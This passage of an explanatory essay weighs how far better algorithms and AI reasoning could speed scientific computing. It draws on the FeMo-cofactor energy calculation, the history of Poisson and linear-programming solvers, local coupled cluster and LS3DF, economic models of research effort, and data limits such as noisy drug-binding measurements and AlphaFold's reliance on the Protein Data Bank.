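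The original model was a poor test because its ground state had no unpaired electrons, which are what make the real cofactor difficult. Chan recounts in a Quantum Frontiers blog post, *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026), that standard methods could solve the model in a few hours on a laptop. They could do this even though a quantum computer would need 108 qubits (quantum bits) to represent the model, and no ordinary computer can store an arbitrary state of 108 qubits.

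In 2019, Chan's group published a more realistic model, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which became the usual benchmark. Its full wavefunction has more than 10³⁵ determinants, compared with about 10¹⁵ in the record calculation on magnesium. One DMRG calculation on the model had an estimated error of 63 kilocalories per mole, which was much too large for the chemists to extrapolate to the exact answer.

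### Ranking many simple states

Zhai, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, overcame the difficulty by considering what the low-energy states look like. The unpaired electrons on each iron atom act together like a small magnet that points up or down. In the low-energy states, three of the seven magnets point against the other four, which gives 35 possible arrangements, called spin isomers. Some of the iron atoms also carry an extra electron. For each spin isomer, there are 18 ways to distribute the extra electrons among the atoms, and each electron can then go into any of five orbitals. This gives 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 configurations, or more if an electron can spread over two atoms.

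Zhai and colleagues found that each low-energy state is fairly close to a single determinant, rather than an inseparable mixture of a great many of these configurations, so coupled cluster has a good determinant to start from. But many such states have nearly the same energy, and a calculation that starts from the wrong one can stay stuck there, however much computing time the chemist uses to refine it. The task was therefore to rank a large number of fairly simple states by energy.

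They also used a separate set of orbitals for each spin. Earlier DMRG calculations on iron-sulfur clusters had used one set for all the electrons, although electrons with opposite spins spread over the cluster in different ways. The separate orbitals themselves account for much of the complexity, so matrices of the same size gave a much better energy. This choice breaks a symmetry of the exact solution, because the calculation settles on one spin pattern while the exact solution blends several closely related ones. The team expects the resulting energy error to be less than 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is acceptable at chemical accuracy but might not be for someone who wanted a far more exact answer.

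Even with these simplifications, the most accurate methods were far too slow to run on every configuration. The team used quick methods to discard most of the configurations, then ran the slow methods on the few that remained.

| Method | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Hartree-Fock, with separate orbitals for each spin | 78,750 starting guesses |
| Coupled cluster with pairs of electrons | 840, or 24 for each spin isomer |
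| Coupled cluster with pairs and triples | 12 to 24 for each spin isomer |
| The most accurate coupled cluster and DMRG calculations | 3 |

Keeping many candidates in the early rounds was important because the quick methods ranked them imperfectly. Hartree-Fock gave one family of spin isomers the lowest energy, as earlier DFT studies had, but the more accurate methods put a second family at almost the same energy. The final energies of at least two spin isomers agreed to within chemical accuracy.

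### How firm the answer is

The final energy comes from two methods with different weaknesses. Coupled cluster struggles when the starting determinant is poor, and DMRG struggles when entanglement is heavy. For one of the leading spin isomers, the team extrapolated to −22,140.4101 hartrees with DMRG and −22,140.4111 hartrees with coupled cluster. (A hartree is about 627.5 kilocalories per mole.) The two estimates differ by only 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The team's more cautious estimate is −22,140.4091 hartrees, give or take 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

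Both figures depend heavily on extrapolation. The largest DMRG calculation gave an energy almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the estimated one. For coupled cluster, the team could not calculate the effect of electrons shifting together in groups of five or more in the full model, so they took the value from a cluster with two iron atoms and multiplied it by about 8, a ratio that had held for smaller groups. This correction came to 2.5 kilocalories per mole, twice the stated uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolations. They estimate that DMRG would need about 4.1 billion processor core-hours to get within 1 kilocalorie per mole directly. By extrapolating, they used about 2.8 million for their DMRG calculations, roughly 1,500 times fewer.

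Later work on the same model is consistent with the result but has not confirmed it. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) represented the wavefunction with a neural network that kept the exact spin symmetry. The network reached a lower energy than a recent DMRG calculation with the same symmetry, but remained above the estimate of Zhai and colleagues. *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials describe iron-sulfur clusters?* (2026) studied another refinement method, which improves a starting state by random sampling. Starting states from coupled cluster seemed more accurate than those from Hartree-Fock but led to worse final energies, so a better starting state does not help every refinement method.

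Even an exact energy for the model would not explain how the enzyme works. The model covers only the cofactor's resting state, and the most common proposal for the reaction has about eight intermediate steps. Daniel Suess, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies nitrogenase, said in Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that the field is "not even close" to a full description of the reaction. Chan agrees that the total energy of a model is an artificial target, because chemistry depends on energy differences between structures.

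The work still has some use beyond the benchmark. Zhai and colleagues expanded the model to 404 orbitals and, separately, added the average electrical effect of the moving protein. The same three families of spin isomers stayed lowest in energy, and an earlier experiment rules out one of them. These larger calculations used a simpler form of coupled cluster, which can misjudge the order of the states by about 5 kilocalories per mole. The method is too coarse to identify the ground state, but it can narrow the candidates and is fast enough for chemists to try on the intermediate steps.

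### The argument over quantum computers

James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, doubts that the result will carry over to other molecules. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers can work out any one system if they spend 20 years on it. He also expects the main advantage of quantum computers to be in simulating how a system changes over time, which calculating a ground-state energy does not test.

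Other critics have compared the calculation to a sampling task that Google ran on a quantum chip in 2019. Researchers later reproduced the task with ordinary computers, but better quantum chips then outperformed ordinary computers again. In his Quantum Frontiers post, Chan replies that theorists have strong evidence that the sampling task is exponentially hard for ordinary computers, but no comparable evidence for the cofactor. He adds that similar strategies have worked on iron-sulfur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that no known enzyme cofactor contains more transition metal atoms than this one. His reply is reasonable for iron-sulfur clusters, but it mostly doesn't address Whitfield's doubt about other kinds of molecules.

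Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, compared costs on a wider range of systems. They assumed that a future quantum computer with millions of physical qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, the price of a present-day machine with 36 qubits. Even on this generous assumption, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven systems they priced. The exception was the FeMo-cofactor, for which the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated. Their own calculations on the cofactor did not converge, so they can't be used to check the energy that Zhai and colleagues found.

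The number of orbitals did not predict these costs well. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron-sulfur cluster with 36 orbitals but about 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, because ordinary methods handle the catalyst easily.

Koh and colleagues also found that some published reference energies were wrong. For one model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, a published DMRG energy was at least 20 kilocalories per mole too high. When they repeated the calculation, it could settle on the wrong state and still pass the usual test, that the energy has stopped changing. Starting from a different state gave the lower energy, even with much smaller matrices. Anyone who trusted the published energy might have concluded that the molecule was intrinsically hard, when the calculation had settled on the wrong state.

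### What remains hard, and what more reasoning could add

Strongly correlated materials are still difficult. The best-known examples are the cuprates, copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Even in the simple Hubbard model, several kinds of electronic order have almost the same energy. Chan judged in 2024 that a tenfold gain in accuracy would probably settle which has the lowest. With the tensor network he examined, the computation needed grows as the fourth power of the accuracy, so this gain would take about 10,000 times more computation, which could be infeasible until someone finds a better method. Real cuprates also have weakly correlated electrons, vibrating atoms and temperature effects, and Chan considered the field far from predicting the temperature at which a new cuprate would start to superconduct.

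The FeMo-cofactor gives some reason to expect that better methods exist. The benchmark model went unsolved for about seven years. Zhai and colleagues solved it without a leading supercomputer by recognizing that the states were simple and numerous, choosing orbitals that suited them, and writing new software for high-order coupled cluster. Much of this work is reasoning and programming, which AI can do in large amounts. An AI system could also try many more candidate simplifications than a research group has time for.

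It is harder to say how often such a search would succeed. The cofactor had a simple structure, as chemists had suspected for decades from experiments and rougher calculations. An AI would have nothing to discover in a material without such a structure, and nobody can tell in advance which materials those are. Inventing approximations faster would also increase the need for checking. Koh and colleagues exposed the P450 error by running a second, independent method on the same problem, so an AI would have to spend part of its computing time on such checks.

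## What past algorithmic gains in scientific computing show

The FeMo-cofactor is a single case of a better method helping. Scientific computing has a longer record, starting in the 1940s. Better algorithms have saved as much computing time as better hardware for some problems, but almost none for many others.

### The Poisson equation

The Poisson equation gives the electrical potential that a set of charges produces. Many DFT programs solve it in every round of their calculation to find how strongly the electron density repels itself. A computer usually solves for the potential at the points of a grid. A cube with n points along each side has n³ unknown values, and each one depends on its six neighbours and on the charge at its own point, so the program has to solve n³ equations at once.

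Elimination, the method pupils learn for two equations with two unknowns, uses one equation to remove an unknown from the others, then repeats. For N equations it takes about ⅔N³ operations, which on this grid grows as n⁹. A program can reduce this by numbering the points layer by layer. No equation then links points more than n² places apart, so the program can skip most of the coefficients, which are zero. This banded elimination takes about n² × n² operations for each of the n³ unknowns, or n⁷ in total.

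Later methods start from a guess and improve it. Successive over-relaxation sweeps through the grid, adjusting each value to fit its neighbours and overshooting a little. The conjugate gradient method computes each correction so that it does not undo the earlier ones. Both are slow to remove errors that stretch across the whole cube, because each step passes information only between neighbours. Multigrid moves these errors to a coarser grid, where they span fewer points and a few sweeps can remove them. Each coarser grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so together they add only about a seventh to the work of a sweep.

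*Petaflop/s, seriously* (Keyes, 2007) lists how the number of operations fell. The last column gives the gains for n = 64, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

| Year | Method | Operations grow as | Gain over 1947 at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 1 |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | about 44,000 times |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n³·⁵ log n | about 350,000 times |
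| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | about 17 million times |

A 17-million-fold speedup cuts six months of computing to about a second. Keyes points out that hardware sped up by the same factor over the same roughly 36 years, if its speed doubled every 18 months in line with Moore's law.

That tie depends on the size of the grid and on the starting year. The algorithmic gain is a factor of n⁴, which is only 10,000 at n = 10 but a trillion at n = 1,000. Most of the gain at n = 64 also came in the first three years. Between 1950 and 1984, algorithms improved by a factor of about 400, while hardware doubling every 18 months would have improved by a factor of nearly 7 million.

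These figures count operations, which are only a rough guide to computing time. Methods such as conjugate gradients spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. *The co-evolution of computational physics and high-performance computing* (Dongarra and Keyes, 2024) reports that such methods typically run at about 1% of a computer's top speed, whereas multiplying large matrices can come close to it. An algorithm that needs a thousand times fewer operations may therefore be much less than a thousand times faster.

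### Why the exponent stopped falling

Multigrid's exponent cannot fall any further, because a program needs at least n³ operations to read the n³ input charges and write the n³ output potentials. The hardness of this problem is therefore known to within a constant factor. No one knows the hardness of computing the ground-state energies of ordinary molecules nearly as precisely. Ulrich Rüde, who designs such solvers, stresses that the constant factor is what matters once the work grows almost linearly. In *Efficient Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2025), he also notes that users often need only some quantity derived from the solution.

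This limit applies only to a fixed grid, so researchers who can't find a faster solver may still be able to make the problem smaller. A program can reach the same accuracy with fewer points by using a fine grid near the atoms and a coarse one elsewhere. It also doesn't need to read n³ numbers if the charges follow a short formula.

The earlier gains also came from using special features of the problem. For the square, two-dimensional version of the grid, Netlib's *The Importance of Exploiting Mathematical Structure* lists methods whose work grows as N³, N², N¹·⁵ and N, where N is the number of unknowns. Plain elimination works for nearly any set of equations. Each faster method relies on more knowledge about the equations, such as which coefficients are zero, and so works for fewer problems. Multigrid works very well for the Poisson equation and similar equations but can fail on an arbitrary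 set of the same size.

### The linear-programming benchmark

A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan under simple limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make, given its machines and materials. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one benchmark model of this kind would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

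The figures come from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel and became famous through a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST concluded that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the data behind this conclusion covered only linear solvers, citing a 2002 paper by Robert Bixby. Nobody knew whether other algorithms had improved as quickly.

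Even for linear programming, how much of the speedup comes from hardware and how much from algorithms depends on the test. The economist Robin Hanson quotes another comparison on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in which the two contributed about equally over some 20 years.

Multiplying the two factors can also make a forecast too optimistic. Grötschel's total describes gains that had already happened together, but future gains may interfere with each other. Johnson (2013) warns in *Where Has HPC's Math Gone?* that when supercomputers become more complicated, programmers often return to simpler, slower algorithms that are easier to run on them. The computer then performs more operations per second but may take longer to reach the answer.

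### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson studied a broader sample. They looked at the courses of 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subfields, including numerical analysis, cryptography and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They listed the problems described as important in these books and traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,137 research papers.

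Each of the 113 families contained all the algorithms for one problem. An algorithm counted as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of operations grow more slowly with problem size. The comparison with hardware used processor speeds from 1978 to 2017, as measured by a standard test.

Nearly half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because an algorithm with polynomial growth replaced one with exponential growth. How much the rest improved depended strongly on problem size.

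| Number of data items | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Slowing the growth of work with input size saves more on larger inputs. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, the work for n stored items fell from n to log n. That makes the search about 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million. For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceeded gains from hardware only at about a trillion items.

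Chemists can gain a great deal from better algorithms even though they rarely model a million atoms, because their most accurate methods have much higher exponents than most textbook algorithms. When a molecule becomes ten times larger, the running time grows tenfold with an exponent of 1, instead of ten-million-fold with an exponent of 7.

Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors, which would overstate the gains if newer algorithms had much larger ones. They checked the constants for 65% of the families and found almost no difference overall. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception because some algorithms with very low exponents have such large constants that nobody uses them.

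The method probably misses many practical gains. It counts only worst-case improvements, so a linear-programming solver that became thousands of times faster on real factory models might show no progress. It also leaves out approximate algorithms, the kind chemists mostly use.

### Why many algorithms stopped improving

One reason for the lack of progress is that many algorithms had little room left to improve. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) compared the running times of the best known algorithms for the same 113 problems with the proven minimums. For 64% of the problems, the two grew at the same rate as the input size, n, increased. For another 15%, the gap was smaller than a factor of n. Many of the minimums, like the one for the Poisson equation, were simply the time needed to read the input.

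Some of the algorithms Liu counts as optimal are still slow, because the count includes NP-hard problems, whose best known algorithms take exponential time. The proof that these algorithms are optimal assumes that P differs from NP. Liu notes that textbook problems have received unusually close attention, so less-studied problems may have more room for improvement. Even for textbook problems, AI has recently found some faster algorithms.

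When an exact algorithm is too slow, an approximate one may help. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Finding the exact answer for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can find a route through 100,000 stops in minutes, and that route is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied 118 textbook problems and found that approximation had helped with only about 20% of them. They therefore suggest being sceptical that deep learning will find good approximations for most problems.

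That inference is weak for chemistry. Li and colleagues counted only algorithms with a mathematical analysis of their error and running time, and just 28 of the 118 problems had a suitable one. Some of the others were yes-or-no problems, where a nearly correct answer makes little sense, whereas a calculated energy can be approximately right. The main methods of quantum chemistry, including DFT and CCSD(T), have no general guarantee of accuracy, so the survey would have excluded them despite their success.

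### Local coupled cluster

Two cases from chemistry show what a large gain can look like without such a guarantee. Standard CCSD(T) has an exponent of 7 because its orbitals spread over the whole molecule, and the program has to consider how electrons in each of them affect electrons in all the others. In 1983 Peter Pulay proposed using orbitals that each occupy a small region instead. Later programs built on this idea in roughly the following way:

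1. The program converts the spread-out orbitals into local ones.
2. It makes a quick estimate of how much each pair of orbitals contributes to the energy.
3. It drops the pairs that are far apart or treats them with a simpler formula.
4. For each remaining pair, it lets the electrons shift only into a small set of nearby orbitals chosen for that pair.

An orbital has about the same number of close neighbours in a large molecule as in a medium-sized one, so the number of important orbital pairs and most of the computation grow in proportion to the molecule's size. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues applied a method that uses this fact to crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms. Standard CCSD(T) was then practical for a few dozen atoms at most.

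Everything the program leaves out adds a small error. These methods typically recover about 99.9% of the correlation energy, the part that Hartree-Fock misses. For one water molecule, the missing 0.1% is about 0.2 kilocalories per mole. For 100 water molecules it would be about 20, far above the threshold for chemical accuracy. Much of this error cancels when a chemist compares two similar structures, but less of it may cancel when a reaction changes how many pairs are close together. Users can reduce the error by keeping more pairs and orbitals, but the calculation then takes longer.

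Local coupled cluster also has limits. It works best for molecules and insulators. In metals and some large conjugated molecules, correlations extend further, so the program has to keep many more pairs. Like CCSD(T), the method is also weak for strongly correlated electrons. It brings no gain for very small molecules because all the orbitals are close together.

### LS3DF

Wang Lin-Wang and colleagues applied locality to DFT in a method called LS3DF, which won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, in 2008. *超算最高奖得主*, a profile of Wang in the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), reports that the method cut a calculation on 13,824 atoms from an expected four to six weeks to two or three hours, a task speedup of roughly 200 to 500 times. Wang's team put the speedup at about 400 times in their original paper.

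LS3DF cuts the material into fragments and solves each one separately. Wang's team used overlapping fragments of different sizes to avoid the surface errors in Chan's example of a material divided into blocks.

In a closed ring of blocks, for example, the program adds up the energies of every pair of neighbouring blocks. This counts each block twice, so the program then subtracts the energy of each block on its own. The pairs and the single blocks have the same number of artificial surfaces, so most of the surface errors cancel. In three dimensions, the program does the same with fragments of eight, four, two and one blocks.

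The program then joins the fragments' electron densities and solves the Poisson equation for the whole material, which captures the long-range electrical forces. It recalculates the fragments in the new potential and repeats these steps until the density stops changing. The number of fragments grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so DFT's exponent falls from 3 to about 1.

Wang's team reported essentially the same results as ordinary DFT for the materials they tested, so LS3DF lost little accuracy. It still has the errors of the approximate exchange-correlation functional. It is also less general than ordinary DFT, because the surface errors cancel well only if the material has a band gap, which excludes metals. The fragments do not directly provide the orbitals of the whole material, so the team needed a separate calculation to study the states next to the gap. In small systems, the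 overlapping fragments make the method slower than ordinary DFT.

A low exponent for the number of atoms doesn't help a simulation cover more time. According to Huxiu, Wang's team used a machine-learned potential in 2026 to simulate 1.62 trillion atoms. But chipmakers grow thin films in processes that can last tens of minutes, while a simulation typically advances about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. Simulating ten minutes would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, and the steps have to run one after another. Adding processors can make each step faster, but only up to a point.

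### Researcher effort or faster hardware

Whether AI could speed up this kind of progress depends partly on what caused it. If researchers found better algorithms mainly by thinking, more reasoning should produce them sooner, but it would help much less if researchers had to wait for faster computers.

In 2013, Katja Grace, an AI researcher, compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware in six areas: chess, Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming and a type of logic problem called satisfiability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes her results as showing that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The physics examples are weak evidence of a typical rate because, according to a draft of her report that Hanson quotes, Grace selected them afterwards because their software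 had improved.

Hanson finds it odd that the two rates are so similar, since large companies develop hardware while small groups of researchers develop most algorithms. He favors the explanation that hardware gains drive algorithmic gains. Faster computers let researchers test more ideas and make it worthwhile to use algorithms that have a large overhead but scale better to large problems. If he is right, algorithms would improve more slowly when hardware improves more slowly, and AI could do less to speed up algorithmic progress by reasoning alone.

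Some gains clearly did not depend on better hardware. The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced the work for a list of n numbers from order n³ to order n. According to the computer scientist Jon Bentley, the statistician Jay Kadane found the final algorithm within a minute of hearing about the problem at a seminar.

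The textbook record does not fit Hanson's explanation well either. According to Liu, researchers improved about a third of the existing algorithm families in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s, although computers had become vastly faster. Hanson also expected parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors, to keep improving as long as parallel hardware did, but Li and colleagues report that progress on them peaked in the 1980s. However, these counts cover new worst-case results, which researchers can often derive on paper, so they are a poor test of his explanation for methods that researchers have to judge by trying them out.

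In chemistry, the contributions of hardware and ideas are harder to separate. Thirty years passed between Pulay's proposal and the calculation on crambin. Much of the delay came from the research needed to work out which pairs and orbitals to keep. Hardware also mattered, because a local method is useful only when computers can handle molecules large enough to have distant parts. LS3DF suited the computers of 2008 particularly well, since thousands of processors could each work on separate fragments.

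The most careful measurements of this link come from AI research. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with the improvements removed, and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still brought the total to less than 100-fold.

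They then compared two designs at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads a text one word at a time, while the newer transformer processes the words in parallel. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a several hundredfold gain from this change alone, and a gain of about 3,360-fold from all the improvements together. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which helped more at larger scales, accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

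This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the designs. But the gap grows with scale, as it does for the Poisson equation, where multigrid's advantage grows as n⁴. The benefit of an algorithm measured on today's large problems therefore partly reflects the growth of hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look unimportant in small tests, so researchers need a lot of computation to recognize it. An AI searching for better methods in computational chemistry would face a similar difficulty, because the errors of a new local method may become serious only in large molecules, for which standard CCSD(T) takes too long to provide a reference answer.

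### Why more researchers do not multiply the old rate

Suppose that AI multiplied the research effort on some class of algorithms by ten. It is tempting to multiply the past rate of improvement by ten as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a standard model from the economist Charles Jones that shows why this would be wrong:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

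A is the efficiency of the best algorithm, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. A smaller λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A larger β means that percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as the algorithms get better.

If λ and β are both 1, efficiency grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Suppose that effort and efficiency in a field have both doubled every two years, and that AI then makes effort ten times larger and effort stays at that level. The first doubling of efficiency takes three and a half months, the second seven months and the third fourteen. The fourth takes 28 months, which is slower than the old pace. After two years, the algorithms are about 8 times more efficient. If the old growth rate had instead increased tenfold, they would be about 1,000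 times more efficient.

Efficiency grew so steadily in the past because research effort kept growing. If effort rose to a new level and then went on doubling every two years, efficiency would approach ten times what it would otherwise have been, but would eventually return to doubling every two years. A lasting increase in efficiency's growth rate would require effort to grow faster for as long as the increase lasted.

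AI might provide that additional effort, since its developers can run more copies and build better models. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI research could speed itself up, with each better model doing more of the research on the next. They roughly estimate that the effect is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be growing. Chemistry lacks this direct loop because a faster coupled cluster program doesn't make an AI better at inventing the next one, so the additional effort has to come from progress in AI itself.

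More reasoning also helps less if other inputs stay the same. In AI research, experiments use a large share of the computing budget, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss how a shortage of computation could limit what even a large number of AI researchers can achieve. They also consider a process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part takes half the time, making one instantaneous only doubles the overall speed.

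The room left for improvement also differs greatly between problems. Ten times more research would achieve little for the Poisson equation on a fixed grid, where only the constant factor is left to reduce. It could achieve much more for metals. Local coupled cluster loses much of its advantage there and LS3DF does not work well, but nobody has shown that a fast and accurate method is impossible.

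## Data constraints: what reasoning cannot supply

Even the fastest algorithm needs inputs, and a chemist may not have them. How much AI can help depends on why they are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Some results are missing only for lack of computation. For example, researchers need accurate reaction energies to train a new exchange-correlation functional, but nobody has run the calculations that would produce them.

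Other facts come only from measurement. Wang (2026), who works at a quantum-chemistry company, argues for calculated data in *How Quantum Chemistry Fills the AI Gap*, but accepts that nobody can calculate clinical outcomes or complex biological interactions from first principles alone. As computation gets cheaper, scientists can calculate more of what they once had to measure. A protein's shape follows from the same Schrödinger equation as the rest of chemistry, but simulating the atoms as the chain folds takes so long that biologists have mostly had to measure the shape.

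A chemist can also lack facts about a particular object, such as the lump of silicon whose impurities nobody has measured. A cubic centimetre of pure silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, but at room temperature only about 10¹⁰ of its electrons are free to carry current. If one atom in a billion were phosphorus, each phosphorus atom would free one more electron, adding 5 × 10¹³ free electrons and making the silicon conduct several thousand times better. Boron atoms capture free electrons, so adding an equal number of them would bring the conductivity back almost to that of pure silicon.

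Clues about the lump's origin would help. If it came from a solar-cell factory, for instance, its makers probably added boron or phosphorus within a known range. But a technician with a simple electrical probe could measure the conductivity in about a minute. Missing facts about an object cause little trouble when it is small and within reach, but they matter much more when it is a patient's body or the Earth's atmosphere.

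### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is probably the best-known case of AI replacing a slow measurement, and it was trained on a very large number of those measurements.

Biologists have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The archive reached 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026). Scientists added 20,974 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. They determined 53% of these by X-ray crystallography, which requires purifying and crystallizing the protein, and most of the others by electron microscopy.

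*Protein Data Bank PDB fifty three years young* estimates that preserving the data costs about 1% as much as determining the structures. By a conservative estimate from about 2018, when the archive was little more than half its present size, repeating all the experiments would have cost over $13 billion. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineering professor Karthik Duraisamy writes that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind credited AlphaFold with a billion years of PhD work in one year, but that generating its training data had probably taken roughly 100,000 years of such work.

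AlphaFold also uses huge databases of protein sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across many species are probably close in space. The measured structures let DeepMind train the program to turn such clues into atomic positions. The predictions get worse when there are fewer of these clues. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* notes that AlphaFold often does badly on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and on antibodies, which vary a great deal.

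Besides being large, the archive was public and its structures were in a common format. Researchers could also test their programs in CASP, a regular competition that uses the same measures of success for everyone. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that this clear definition of the problem was critical to AlphaFold's success. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science cluster in fields that already have strong data infrastructure.

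DeepMind and its partners have since published structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for every structure biologists had measured. AI can therefore extend a good set of measurements to far more cases, as long as the new cases resemble the measured ones.

The original AlphaFold predicts a single static structure, but many proteins must change shape to function. Most of its training structures also came from crystals, where neighbouring molecules press against each other. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* therefore checks its predictions against proteins measured in solution, but only 1.3% of the structures deposited in 2025 came from NMR. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts where a drug molecule sits on a protein. Drug designers also need to know how tightly the molecule binds, and the public data on binding strength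 are much worse.

### When laboratories disagree about the same molecule

Chemists report the strength of a drug candidate in two main ways. The IC50 is the concentration that cuts some biological activity by half, and it depends on how the experimenter sets up the test, or assay. The Ki describes how strongly the molecule binds to its target protein, so in principle it should depend less on the set-up.

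ChEMBL, a large public database, collects IC50 values from published papers. When Landrum and Riniker (2024) examined it for *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, it contained more than 85,000 IC50 assays. More than 60,000 of these covered fewer than 10 compounds, and only 54 covered more than 500. Researchers who want to train a model on thousands of compounds therefore pool many assays on the same protein. Landrum and Riniker compared the results for compounds that appeared in two assays on the same protein.

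| Values compared | Differ by more than 2 times | Differ by more than 10 times | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, basic checks | 64% | 27% | 38,022 |
| IC50, strict matching of assays | 48% | 13% | 340 |
| Ki, basic checks | 67% | 30% | 7,734 |
| Ki, strict matching | 69% | 32% | 2,434 |
| Ki, strict matching, suspect assays removed | 58% | 25% | 115 |

At room temperature, a tenfold difference in Ki corresponds to about 1.4 kilocalories per mole of binding energy. Nearly a third of the repeated Ki measurements therefore disagreed by more than the margin of error for chemical accuracy. Strict matching made the IC50 values more consistent but removed almost 99% of them.

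This noise limits how accurate a model can appear to be. In the IC50 data with basic checks, two measurements of the same compound typically differed by about a factor of three. If both laboratories made independent errors of similar size, each typically missed the true value by a little over a factor of two. A model that always predicted the true value would still seem wrong by that much on these data, and researchers could not tell it apart from a somewhat worse model.

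A model can be more accurate than its training data if the errors in that data are random, because they partly cancel over many examples and the model may learn the underlying pattern. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel. Some results disagree because laboratories used different temperatures or different variants of a protein, and in that case both results may be right. A model could account for those differences only if the database recorded them.

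Better measurements exist. Landrum and Riniker point out that drug companies hold large, consistent data sets that they rarely publish, mainly to protect their intellectual property. In such cases, a company could end an outside researcher's shortage by sharing its data.

### Predicting how cells respond

A drug that binds tightly to its target may still fail to change the cell as intended. Biologists study such changes by turning a gene up or down and measuring how the activity of other genes shifts. A model that predicted these shifts could save many experiments. Several groups have built "foundation models" for this purpose by training neural networks on gene activity in millions of single cells.

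Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. One test used data from leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. The main baseline added the separate effects of the two genes and used no data on pairs. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

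Simple addition can't find interactions, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The leukaemia data contained about 5,000 interactions, and the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change from an untreated cell.

The models also had to predict the effect of altering genes that did not appear in their training experiments. None consistently beat either the average of the training experiments or a simple linear model. The same linear model consistently did best when it was given added data from experiments that had altered genes in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little. For this task, having data from interventions seems to matter more than the number of cells observed.

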